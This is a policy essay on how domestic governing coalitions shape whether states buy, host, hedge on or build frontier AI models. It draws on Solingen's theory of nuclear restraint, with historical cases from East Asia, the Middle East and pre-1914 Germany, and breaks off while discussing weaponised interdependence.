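# How domestic politics shapes whether states build frontier AI or rely on foreign providers

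## What governments choose between, and who at home has a stake

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these models write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments want them for tax offices, hospitals and armies, and want domestic companies to have them too. The leading models come from firms in the United States, with Chinese firms some months behind. Every other government therefore has to decide whether to buy access from abroad, pay for a model of its own, or do both.

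Officials usually discuss this decision as a question of sovereign AI, a policy of putting some or all of the technology under domestic control, which they tend to justify by the national interest. But a national model programme also directs money to some firms, raises costs for others, and may annoy a trading partner whose market matters to exporters. According to a theory from the study of nuclear weapons, domestic interests like these decide what governments do. The question became more urgent in June 2026, when two American models were suddenly suspended.

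### The AI stack

An AI service depends on layers that people in the industry call the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, models, data and applications. A tax official who types a question into a chatbot is using an application. The application passes the question to a model, a very large set of numbers that a developer has tuned on huge amounts of data. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity. Making the model takes many more of the same chips, running together for weeks or months. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, describes a similar "five-layer cake" and adds talent, capital and research, which policy debates often leave out.

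Chipmaking has fewer suppliers than any other part of the AI supply chain. According to the *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Even the United States, where the main chip designers are based, depends on a foreign manufacturer. China has gone furthest in trying to build the whole supply chain itself, yet *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. A shortage of advanced memory and the weaker performance of each chip limit Huawei's output.

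Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, rate the European Union's members as leaders in every layer of the AI stack except computing hardware, and conclude that almost no country can own the full stack. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, states that donations do not influence its findings, but the donors it lists include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, which have an interest in that conclusion. Even so, the chip figures support the paper's conclusion.

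Most of the countries that might get around the chip problem still can't afford to build frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP.

### Who has the computing power and the models

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Roughly 18% has gone to everyone else. The Chinese figure is probably less reliable than the American one, because customs records may miss some smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate in April. In January, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) gave the older split of about 75% for the United States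 and 15% for China in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, and counted only 32 countries with any AI-specific data centre.

Ownership matters as well as location, since an American firm may own a data centre in Europe or Asia. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The Carnegie Endowment found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an Epoch AI report of 6 November 2026.

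The American lead in models is narrower, and estimates of it differ. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap effectively closed. Both findings can be right, because a developer may need months to make up a few points on a test.

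Every other country is far behind the United States and China. In 2025 American developers released 50 models that Stanford HAI classed as notable, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5. South Korea's total rose to 8 after its science ministry asked for a recount, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). A wider count in the same Stanford index, which includes small and obscure models, lists 1,618 American releases up to 2025, 849 Chinese ones and about 1,200 from the rest of the world. Many countries can therefore make a model, but very few can make one near the frontier.

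### Four steps from buying to building

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts a government's options for acquiring large language models into buying, building and hybrids of the two. A four-step scale is more useful for analysing the politics, because each step up benefits domestic industry more and costs taxpayers more. The steps are reliance, reliance on foreign models hosted at home, hedging, and pursuit.

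Reliance means using foreign providers' models with no serious domestic substitute. Australia's government, for example, signed a 12-month agreement with OpenAI for AI services, though one contract does not determine a country's whole policy. Such agreements are quick to arrange and require buying almost no hardware. They are probably more common than the public record suggests, since governments often keep the contracts confidential. The buyer bears the full cutoff risk, the chance that a foreign government or firm withdraws access to AI the country depends on.

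A government can instead have the foreign model run on machines inside its borders. The OpenAI for Countries programme offers local deployment and some customisation, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project has partnerships in countries including Norway, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese firms also sell local hosting. Zhipu AI, for example, markets locally hosted systems to governments in countries such as Malaysia and Kenya, according to CSET. Local hosting keeps sensitive data in the country and makes it easier to comply with local law. It does much less to reduce the risk of being cut off, because the supplier still decides whether to release a next version and who gets it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), an interview about the institute's survey of this market, grants that such offers meet a real need but warns that they deepen dependence on American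 providers, since a country can hardly switch the cloud that runs its whole AI infrastructure.

A government that hedges keeps relying on foreign frontier models but also pays for smaller or adapted domestic ones as insurance. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that global models cover poorly, and uses American and Chinese technology for much of the rest. Open-weight models have made hedging cheap because their developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download and adapt. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about four months, by Epoch AI's measure, and a foreign government cannot take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. But Chinese developers hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models, by CSET's count, so a government that wants to depend less on the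 United States may well start with a Chinese model.

Pursuit means funding or protecting a domestic effort to train models at or near the frontier. In South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project, the science ministry evaluates competing teams in rounds. In August 2026 the ministry advanced Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, with 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the three teams, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Eight days later the testing firm Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third behind the United States and China. On its index, Motif Technologies' Motif 3 scored 47 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, the two best results outside those two countries, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). South Korea's third place reflects the number of competent developers it has, and no Korean model has caught up with the leaders.

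Governments mix these routes. South Korea has a Stargate partnership and its own contest, whose contestants train on American chips, so the state pursues one layer and relies on foreign providers for another. A country's place on the scale is the highest step on which it spends serious money. Separating hedging from pursuit takes some judgement. An effort counts as pursuit here only if it aims at the frontier, but Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked on SEA-LION or the Swiss model Apertus, class both of those models as building, along with the Emirati Falcon models.

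### The domestic groups

AI developers have the most to gain from a national programme, which can bring them chips, public contracts and a government as first customer. Distrust of foreign providers already creates demand for their products. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) presents France's Mistral as a way for European companies to use AI without handing data to American companies. Public programmes also alienate some developers, such as Motif, which missed the Korean shortlist despite its score. Developers rarely want protection from imports at every stage of the supply chain, and protection for models combined with free trade in chips would suit them best. Stanford HAI found that few of the smaller firms selling sovereign AI are fully domestic, and most need Nvidia's chips, an American cloud partner or a foreign model.

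Cloud and chip companies profit from sovereignty as long as governments buy it from them. Nvidia offers its "AI Factories", data centres designed for AI, in more than 25 countries. It typically builds them with a domestic telecoms company, which gives a local firm with political connections a reason to support the deal. Nvidia can profit at every step of the scale, including pursuit. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are more exposed because they earn money from hosting, and they lose business when a state builds its own cloud or reserves contracts for local suppliers. Song and colleagues call what these companies sell "sovereignty as a service" and argue that it can make a state look autonomous while deepening its dependence.

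Exporters of goods gain little from a domestic model and could lose a great deal. They worry about retaliation risk, the chance that a trading partner punishes a state for favouring domestic AI. The AI boom has raised the stakes. An Allianz Trade study, summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, found that exports grew year on year by 62% in Taiwan and 105% in South Korea in the first two months of 2026, and that American purchases of advanced AI-related products had tripled since 2023. Companies that sell into that market don't want their government to get into a dispute with Washington over a national model. Exporters of services, such as banks and outsourcing firms, also depend on moving customer data across borders. Rules that require people to use a domestic model, or that keep data at home, are more likely to antagonise other governments than training a model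 is. The Stanford HAI index cites a Reuters report that American diplomats were ordered in 2026 to push back against other countries' data sovereignty plans.

Firms that use AI want the best model at the lowest price and mostly do not care where it comes from. Tanner and colleagues warn that domestic systems may perform worse than foreign ones and leave the host country less competitive. An optional domestic model costs these firms only their share of the taxes that fund it, and gives them a fallback and some bargaining power with foreign providers. Being required to use it, however, could hurt them badly. Although these firms are numerous, they are scattered across the economy, so they may well have little political influence for their number.

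Defence and security agencies care more about control than price. An army that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud risks leaks and remote interference, and foreign law may compel the provider to hand the data over. Similar risks apply to AI that manages power grids or emergency response. A domestic model can address these risks, but an agency has a different security problem if its rivals use better systems. Agencies may therefore hedge by asking for a domestic model to handle secrets and foreign frontier models for work that needs more capability.

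Finance ministries weigh a modest annual fee for foreign AI against an open-ended commitment to build their own. European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, by the Stanford HAI index's count, while private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Models lose value quickly, so a ministry that pays for one training run has to expect a request for the next. Tanner and colleagues call this danger stranded investment. In return for its spending, the ministry can hope for a domestic industry that pays tax, and less money going abroad in fees.

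Elected politicians gain political credit from domestic AI. When Artificial Analysis published its ranking, a former AI secretary to the South Korean president hailed it as official recognition of the country's third place and, according to Money Today, as an achievement of the firms in the project. The ministry's request for a recount of notable models suggests a similar desire for recognition. In November 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a European preference in public procurement. A later government may bear the cost of a failed programme, which probably makes starting one more appealing.

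### Two kinds of openness

Several of these groups depend on foreign markets or foreign technology, but they should not be treated as a single bloc in favor of openness, because a country can be open in two ways. Openness to trade in general is the extent to which its firms and workers depend on buying and selling abroad, which the ratio of trade to GDP roughly indicates. Openness to foreign technology is the extent to which the country lets foreign AI and internet companies sell their services there and lets data leave its borders.

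A country's openness to trade in goods often differs from its openness to foreign technology companies. China has for years sold manufactured goods all over the world, while its internet controls drove out Google and Yahoo and excluded Facebook and Twitter. India has long protected its farms and factories with high tariffs, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of its cloud. Rules that require companies to keep data within a country's borders show a similar mismatch. The Stanford HAI index lists 77 such measures up to 2024 in East Asia and the Pacific, which has some of the most trade-dependent economies in the world, and 3 in North America. East Asia has many more governments to pass such rules, but the gap is still wide.

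A country's openness to trade in goods can differ from its openness to foreign AI because restricting each hurts different groups. A tariff war hurts exporters. A ban on foreign AI services hurts the firms that use them and the local partners that resell them, but it may hardly affect a factory that exports furniture. If a trading partner threatens to restrict furniture imports over the treatment of its AI companies, however, furniture exporters gain a reason to defend foreign AI providers.

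Most countries offer no evidence on when the groups that gain from openness can keep a government from pursuing frontier AI, because their governments have no choice to make. Around 160 countries have no AI data centre at all and rely on foreign providers because they lack the means to build their own. At most a few dozen governments can choose restraint, meaning that they decide not to pursue a capability they could attempt. South Korea is one of them, and a difficult case to explain, because its government chose pursuit even though its exporters have more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than almost anyone.

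## The theory that governing coalitions decide, and its origin in nuclear restraint

South Korea's leaders faced a comparable choice over nuclear weapons in the 1970s. They considered building a bomb in 1971, when North Korea was hostile and the Vietnam War and Washington's opening to Beijing had given them reason to doubt American protection. Yet in 1975 President Park Chung-hee's government cancelled the young programme and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, the political scientist Etel Solingen (1994) traced the decision to the groups that kept Park in power. They depended on exports, foreign loans and foreign technology, and the United States was threatening a major break in economic relations.

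Most scholars had explained nuclear decisions by external threats. Solingen objected that several countries had changed their nuclear policies over thirty years even though the threats to them had hardly changed. In *Nuclear Logics*, a 2007 study of nine countries, Solingen also set out to explain why whole regions differed. Between China's first test in 1964 and North Korea's in 2006, no other East Asian state tested a nuclear weapon, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all renounced them. In the Middle East, Iraq, Libya, Israel, Iran and, until about 1971, Egypt either sought nuclear weapons or were strongly suspected of seeking them.

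### Who bears the cost of a bomb

The argument starts from the premise that leaders stay in power only with the support of firms, workers, voters and parts of the state, which gain different things from the world economy. According to Solingen, exporters, their smaller suppliers, large banks, central bankers and people who can move their money abroad usually want open markets, as do many skilled workers, scientists and managers. Firms that compete with imports want protection. State employees, unskilled workers, many small businesses, armies that fear budget cuts, and politicians who hand out jobs in state companies often oppose opening the economy too.

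A governing coalition is the group of supporters who keep a government in power. Outward-looking coalitions depend on exports, foreign investment and access to foreign technology, while inward-looking ones depend on trade protection, state enterprise, military industry and nationalism.

An outward-looking government risks much more by pursuing a bomb than one that trades little and borrows little abroad. From the 1970s the United States, and later other suppliers, restricted aid, finance and technology for countries whose nuclear intentions looked doubtful. An outward-looking government could lose loans, export markets and the goodwill of major powers, along with the reputation for predictability that attracts investors.

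These costs matter at home only if foreigners link trade to nuclear policy. In Solingen's example, importers of advanced computers have a reason to lobby on their country's nuclear policy only if it affects their supply of computers. Restraint therefore depends on how ready foreign governments are to punish, as well as on how strong exporters are at home. No treaty forbids a domestic AI model, so building one may provoke far less punishment than building a bomb.

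Solingen argues that exporters have their own reasons to oppose a bomb programme. It enlarges state agencies, secret budgets and protected industries, which are the outward-looking coalition's rivals at home. It can also be very expensive. One projection for India put the cost at three quarters of the spending in a proposed five-year plan. In Argentina and Brazil, the large nuclear investments of the 1970s were among the main programmes cut when governments shrank the state over the following two decades. Restraint can therefore help a reforming leader both please foreign lenders and weaken domestic opponents. An inward-looking leader has the opposite incentives, because a bomb rewards the army and the nuclear establishment and pleases nationalists.

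Solingen limits the theory to what she calls fence-sitters, states that could go either way. She excludes the first five nuclear powers, which decided in a different era. She describes the link between coalitions and nuclear policy as a pattern with exceptions.

### Logrolling and mixed positions

Coalitions hold together through logrolling, in which groups that want different things support one another's demands. Landowners vote for a navy they don't need, and steelmakers vote for a grain tariff that raises the price of their workers' bread, because each group cares most about what it gets in return. Logrolling can win a majority for a package whose parts would fail separately. It also tends to make policy more extreme, since no member wants to endanger the deal by questioning another's share. Leaders then need a story that justifies the package to the people who pay for it. The political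 scientist Jack Snyder calls this mythmaking, and in inward-looking coalitions the story is usually nationalist.

Real governments rarely match either type exactly. Solingen also describes hybrid coalitions, which can bring together groups with little in common. She and the political scientist Peter Gourevitch later mapped positions on two axes, support for economic openness and support for international security institutions. A typical exporter favours both and a typical nationalist rejects both, but some governments favour only one. China in the early 1990s wanted foreign trade and investment but resisted international rules on security, human rights and the environment. South Korea in the 1950s did roughly the opposite, sheltering its industry from imports while depending on an American alliance.

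In 1994 Solingen suspected that China's position would become hard to maintain, because foreign governments were losing patience with states that accepted only the rules they liked. But China's trade grew enormously over the next two decades. A state with a large enough market can apparently separate the two axes for a long time, which makes the theory less reliable for big countries than small ones.

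The ratio of trade to GDP is also a poor guide to a coalition's strength. Solingen (2014), in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, notes that South Korea's ratio was only about 20% in 1963, close to North Korea's, when Park adopted a strategy of growth through exports. The future that Park and his supporters were counting on mattered more than the existing ratio. Rising trade can even strengthen a coalition's opponents, because people who lose from trade organise against it.

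### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's nuclear restraint has several explanations. After the war its leaders followed the Yoshida Doctrine, named after Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida, under which Japan relied on the United States for defence and concentrated on economic growth. The Liberal Democratic Party built its long rule on that growth. Much of the public was also deeply averse to nuclear weapons, and Japanese institutions made it harder to acquire them. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book, Solingen accepts that these causes together made the outcome almost inevitable, so it cannot be attributed to any one of them. She does give the growth strategy a special role, because she sees it as having held the other causes together.

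The timing partly supports her. Japan made its critical decisions in the 1970s, when the alliance was at its weakest and President Richard Nixon and other American officials hinted that they would tolerate, or perhaps even welcome, a Japanese bomb. If American opposition had been the main obstacle, those hints should have increased Japanese interest, but strong domestic demand never appeared. Japan also took seven years to ratify the NPT, so it is hard to credit the treaty for Japan's restraint.

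American pressure was much stronger in South Korea. Exporters depended on investors, lenders and customers who were mostly American or Japanese, and the economy was growing by more than 10% a year. The country also imported its oil and was counting on nuclear power plants that Western suppliers could withhold if it broke its commitments. Park's regime relied heavily on the military, which might have been expected to want the bomb, so Solingen finds it all the more striking that economic considerations prevailed.

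But Park had much the same supporters in 1971, when his government considered a bomb, as in 1975, when it gave the bomb up, so his coalition alone cannot explain the change. The American threat better explains the timing. The coalition explains why the threat worked, because Park had tied his political future to economic growth that Washington could interrupt. South Korea is therefore good evidence that an outward-looking coalition makes a government responsive to foreign pressure, but weak evidence that it produces restraint without such pressure.

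Taiwan faced a greater danger than either of the others. China threatened to invade, tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and then drew closer to the United States, whose commitment to Taiwan looked less and less certain. American officials pressed Taiwan to stop its nuclear work, and it complied. The analyst Joseph Yager had left open the question of why Taiwan gave in so readily when other governments had resisted similar demands. Solingen answers that the ruling party, the Kuomintang, had staked its survival on prosperity. It needed foreign investment, favourable access to export markets and imported nuclear technology, and it was using exports to build up foreign reserves to compensate for its diplomatic isolation. Some people in Taiwan's government and elite also opposed the weapons.

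"So readily" overstates Taiwan's willingness to stop. Taiwan secretly resumed sensitive nuclear work, and the United States had to force it to stop again in 1988. Taiwan's dependence on exports evidently did not remove the temptation, although it gave Washington something to threaten each time.

### The Middle East, North Korea and India

The Middle Eastern leaders in Solingen's study mostly relied on domestic markets, state and military industry, and nationalism. Sanctions threatened fewer of the people whose support they needed, and a nuclear programme could help them against domestic rivals. Oil revenue probably made it easier to govern without the support of exporters of other goods. In the most extreme case, Iraq under Saddam Hussein, only foreign military force kept the regime from getting a bomb, in 1981 and again in 1991. Egypt broke with the regional pattern after 1971 and soon began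 to open its economy to foreign investors, as one would expect from the theory.

Israel fits the theory less well. Its neighbours threatened its existence, and it kept its undeclared nuclear capability even as its economy became far more open. Solingen notes that Israel's electoral system prevents any one coalition from dominating, but this makes it hard to say what the theory predicts for Israel.

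North Korea comes closest to the pure inward-looking type. Its rulers built their legitimacy on *juche*, or self-reliance, and a bomb would demonstrate independence and technical skill. After a weak attempt at economic reform, and under pressure from Moscow and Washington, the country ratified the NPT in 1985 but kept resisting full inspections. Solingen argues that the few North Koreans who favoured reform then lost to the hardliners because foreign governments never delivered the economic ties they had promised. In March 1993 the government announced that it would leave the treaty. If she is right, foreign governments can weaken an outward-looking faction by failing to deliver rewards as well as by imposing penalties.

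India allows a comparison over time within one country. Its leaders protected domestic industry for decades and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Morarji Desai, whose government of 1977 took the first steps towards a more open economy, firmly opposed nuclear weapons. In 1991, the reforming government of P.V. Narasimha Rao neither accepted nor fully rejected a Pakistani proposal for a nuclear-free zone. These cases fit the theory, but India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seven years into the reforms, under the nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party. The party's nationalism fits the theory, but its continued opening of the economy after the tests does not.

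### How an outward-looking coalition loses: Germany before 1914

Germany before the First World War had large exporters, international banks and growing foreign trade, yet its inward-looking coalition won. This coalition, which historians have called "iron and rye", joined the heavy industrialists of the Ruhr to the Junkers, the landowners of Prussia, with the military as a third partner. In Solingen's account, its central bargain gave industry a battle fleet and an aggressive foreign policy, and gave the Junkers grain tariffs and continued political dominance. The tariffs helped pay for the ships, so workers paid through higher food prices and the government did not have to tax wealth directly.

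Protection had already weakened the supporters of open trade. Germany introduced high tariffs in 1879, and the state later encouraged companies in industry and banking to form cartels, in which they agreed not to compete. Firms that could sell at high prices in a closed market had little reason to campaign for an open one. Leo von Caprivi, chancellor in the early 1890s, tried to change this with trade treaties that lowered grain tariffs in return for access to foreign markets. He understood that more trade would create more supporters of trade. The Junkers organised against him and forced him out, and over time protectionists won majorities even in chambers of commerce.

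The opponents of protection were also divided. Exporters and workers both wanted cheaper food, but they disagreed about property and taxes, and many businessmen feared the Social Democrats more than they disliked tariffs. Traders, bankers and exporting industrialists founded the Hansa League in 1909. The Kaiser and the iron-and-rye camp attacked it, and it then split and declined.

Winning votes would not have been enough in any case. The Social Democrats, who opposed both the agricultural tariffs and Prussian militarism, became the largest party in 1912 with about a third of the seats in parliament. But parliament could only approve the budget, not control the government. The Kaiser chose the chancellor and the head of the navy, and a conservative civil service carried out policy. The groups with the most to lose from a war had no control over the army or the officials who would start one.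 In June 1914 the banker Max Warburg told the Kaiser that every year of peace would make Germany stronger, but he had no way to make the Kaiser follow his advice.

Nationalism drew away members the coalition needed. The moderate wing of the National Liberal Party, which some banks and exporters had backed at first, allied with the main association of heavy industry in 1906 and later gave way to the nationalists on foreign policy, partly to win elections. Solingen describes outbidding, in which each faction tries to look more patriotic than the next and moderates end up with positions they would not have chosen.

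Events abroad strengthened the same people. Russia and the United States protected their own markets, and the French treaties that had kept European tariffs fairly low collapsed, so German exporters had a weaker case for openness. Russians saw the German grain tariffs of 1887 as an economic declaration of war. Nationalists in each country could cite nationalists in other countries as proof that they had been right. When France, Russia and Britain tried to restrain Germany, the German war party cited this as evidence of encirclement.

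Historians still dispute how much Germany's domestic politics contributed to the war, and Solingen does not claim that its coalition was a sufficient cause. The case is still useful for understanding when exporters can restrain a government, because it shows how they failed. Trade was growing throughout, but protection had reduced the number of firms that wanted openness, the army and civil service were beyond their influence, nationalism divided the moderates, and foreign protectionism left the moderates with little to promise. A single case cannot show which of these four weaknesses mattered most.

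### Rival explanations

Solingen argues that a superpower's security guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear restraint. Many analysts credit American protection for the restraint of South Korea and Taiwan, reasoning that a protected state does not need its own bomb. But Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all gave up nuclear ambitions without a superpower's guarantee. Britain, France and Pakistan built bombs despite American commitments, and North Korea pursued one under Chinese and Soviet protection. Solingen adds that relying on an alliance instead of self-reliance was itself a choice that served a strategy of growth through trade.

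Her list of countries is persuasive evidence against the claim that security guarantees explain nuclear restraint in general. But guarantees could still explain it in East Asia, as she partly concedes when she calls Japan, South Korea and Taiwan easy cases for the alliance argument. All three had both American protection and an outward-looking coalition, so we cannot tell from these cases which one caused the restraint. The dates are also a problem for her account of why they chose alliances. South Korea signed its defence treaty with the United States in 1953, a decade before Park turned to exports, so his coalition cannot have created the alliance, though it had reasons to keep it.

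Neorealists explain what states do by the distribution of power among them. They hold that external threats matter most and that domestic politics affects only the details. Solingen replies that many states in dangerous positions, including Vietnam, Singapore and Jordan, never acquired nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons capabilities for two decades in a comparatively safe region. Solingen also finds the theory too vague to test, because it does not specify in advance how great a threat must be before a state seeks nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, the same threats to Japan could have justified acquiring them, relying on the American nuclear umbrella or building up conventional forces.

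The neorealist argument is still persuasive where the danger is extreme, as in Israel's case, or where a rival has just tested a weapon, as India had in 1974 when Pakistan was weighing its own programme. Solingen accepts that the balance of power can matter more than domestic survival in some cases. But she rejects the idea that threats lead to decisions without being shaped by domestic politics, and the evidence favours her on that narrower point.

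Other research looks at individual leaders. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, pairs Solingen with Jacques Hymans, whose model attributes the pursuit of a bomb to leaders with "oppositional nationalism". These leaders see their nation as locked in conflict with an enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. Fear makes them want a bomb, and pride makes them believe their country can build one. The model may work best for closed regimes, where few people can restrain the ruler. It explains Park less well, because he considered a bomb and then cancelled the effort, presumably without changing his idea of the nation. Solingen's theory can also partly explain which leaders reach office, since coalitions favour candidates who serve their interests. But a coalition usually has more than one acceptable candidate, and whether a cautious or a reckless one takes office could still decide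 the outcome.

Democracy explains nuclear restraint less well than governing coalitions do. Military dictatorships in Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation in 1980, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up the bomb.

The most serious remaining problem is the evidence for motives. Solingen argues that nuclear weapons are a hard test for a theory based on domestic politics, because leaders can publicly justify nuclear decisions only by national security. If domestic politics matters even there, it probably matters elsewhere. But because leaders don't state domestic motives publicly, scholars have to infer them from what governments did. In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, a review of Solingen's and Hymans's books, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) praise both books as among the best of contemporary social science but find that Solingen and Hymans tend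 to overinterpret evidence.

Solingen's theory also risks circular reasoning. She criticises neorealists for concluding that a threat was severe only after a state has tested a bomb, but researchers would make a similar mistake if they labelled a coalition inward-looking because it pursued a bomb. They can avoid this if they classify coalitions by their trade and budget policies before looking at their weapons. Solingen's *Mapping Internationalization* compared 98 coalitions in 19 states from 1948 to 1993 and found that the outward-looking ones tended to avoid weapons of mass destruction.

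## Carrying the theory over to AI: when exporters stop holding a government back

In Solingen's theory, exporters oppose a nuclear programme because foreign governments will penalise them for it. That reasoning depends on facts about nuclear weapons. A treaty forbids most states to acquire them, lenders and suppliers punish governments that seek them, no company can sell them, and firms don't lose business when their country lacks them. Hardly any of this holds for AI. A German carmaker may depend on foreign markets as much as Park's supporters did and still not object to a national model.

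### How a model differs from a bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of a fear, shared by the United States and the Soviet Union, that nuclear weapons would spread. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might acquire them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, and the two superpowers began to cooperate quietly to prevent it. Under the treaty that followed, a state that started a bomb programme was breaking a commitment, and inspectors could look for evidence of one. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) credits the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civil reactors for material going to military use, with discovering several violations and helping to reverse most of them.

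AI has no equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and no international agency inspects data centres for frontier models. The campaigner Andrea Miotti has proposed a treaty banning superintelligence, which *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) calls rather draconian. A ban looks remote for the same reason that the nuclear treaty took so long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument that the superpowers could agree on non-proliferation only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread. The United States and China, by contrast, are still competing to get other countries to use their AI.

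Sanctions for pursuing AI are rare too. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it did so to slow a rival, and China could hardly have escaped the restrictions by cancelling one model. Penalties against friendly states are still mostly predictions. Leicht (2026) proposes in *The Moonshot* that a group of middle-sized democracies build frontier AI together, and expects American pressure on the project to spread to trade and security cooperation. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge University, cites the American visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, as punishment for defying American interests. But Breton was known for regulating technology companies, and Europe's model developers faced no comparable penalty.

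Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, adds that international trade rules cover few digital measures and that retaliatory tariffs are poorly suited to disputes over such measures. Governments that follow the rules should therefore be less likely to retaliate, but a government that ignores the rules can put a tariff on cars over a dispute about software.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can also earn fees and attract investors. The people who build models often belong to a different part of the economy from the armies and protected industries that wanted bombs. An AI developer may raise capital abroad, train on American chips and sell to foreign customers. France's AI strategy combines the domestic developer Mistral with data centres partly financed by MGX, an Emirati investment fund. A government can therefore pursue AI without moving towards the inward-looking coalition.

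Some exporters even support national AI projects. SoftBank, Sony and Honda back Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. Sony and Honda earn much of their income abroad, and under Solingen's theory we would expect companies like these to oppose such a project.

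Restraint also hurts exporters more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Exporters had no use for the bomb, but they use AI for software, design and customer service, and a government that gives up on a domestic model leaves them dependent on a foreign one. The closest nuclear parallel to this dependence is reliance on American military protection. Losing that protection would have endangered everyone in the country, whereas losing access to a model stops work at particular firms, which gives them their own reason to lobby.

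### The case against the nuclear analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the comparison more broadly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were responding to technology leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called for an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one.

Their argument begins with how widely people use AI. It has uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI is also harder for suppliers to withhold. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can provide. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but smugglers have taken many chips to China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms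 reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn describe non-proliferation as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that nobody else can get.

All this is a strong argument against copying the nuclear treaty. It applies less directly to Solingen's theory, because her theory concerns who at home bears the burden of a policy, a question that makes sense for any technology. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, makes a similar point about the analogy in general, which is that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

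Because AI is so widely used, many more groups have a stake in the decision than did with nuclear technology, including banks and hospitals, which have views on AI suppliers but had none on uranium. Cheap, partial efforts are also worthwhile with AI because even a small model is useful. A partly completed nuclear weapon has very little value, although a civil nuclear industry can shorten the path to a complete one.

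If suppliers cannot keep AI from anyone for long, foreign governments can do little to stop a national programme, but companies also have less need of one because they can switch suppliers after a cutoff. Some evidence of switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to the model of their choice. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching, and a bank with an American model deeply integrated into its systems would switch more slowly. Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that access will spread over ten years, but a company can still lose a great deal in the weeks after a cutoff.

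### Dependence as a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that some global networks have made coercion easier. Many scholars once thought that economic ties made it harder, because each side needed the other and trade ran through too many firms for any government to control. But a newcomer to a network usually connects to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. The companies that built them wanted efficiency and profit, and governments discovered the political uses afterwards.

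A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. The state may also be able to shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs the right domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders.

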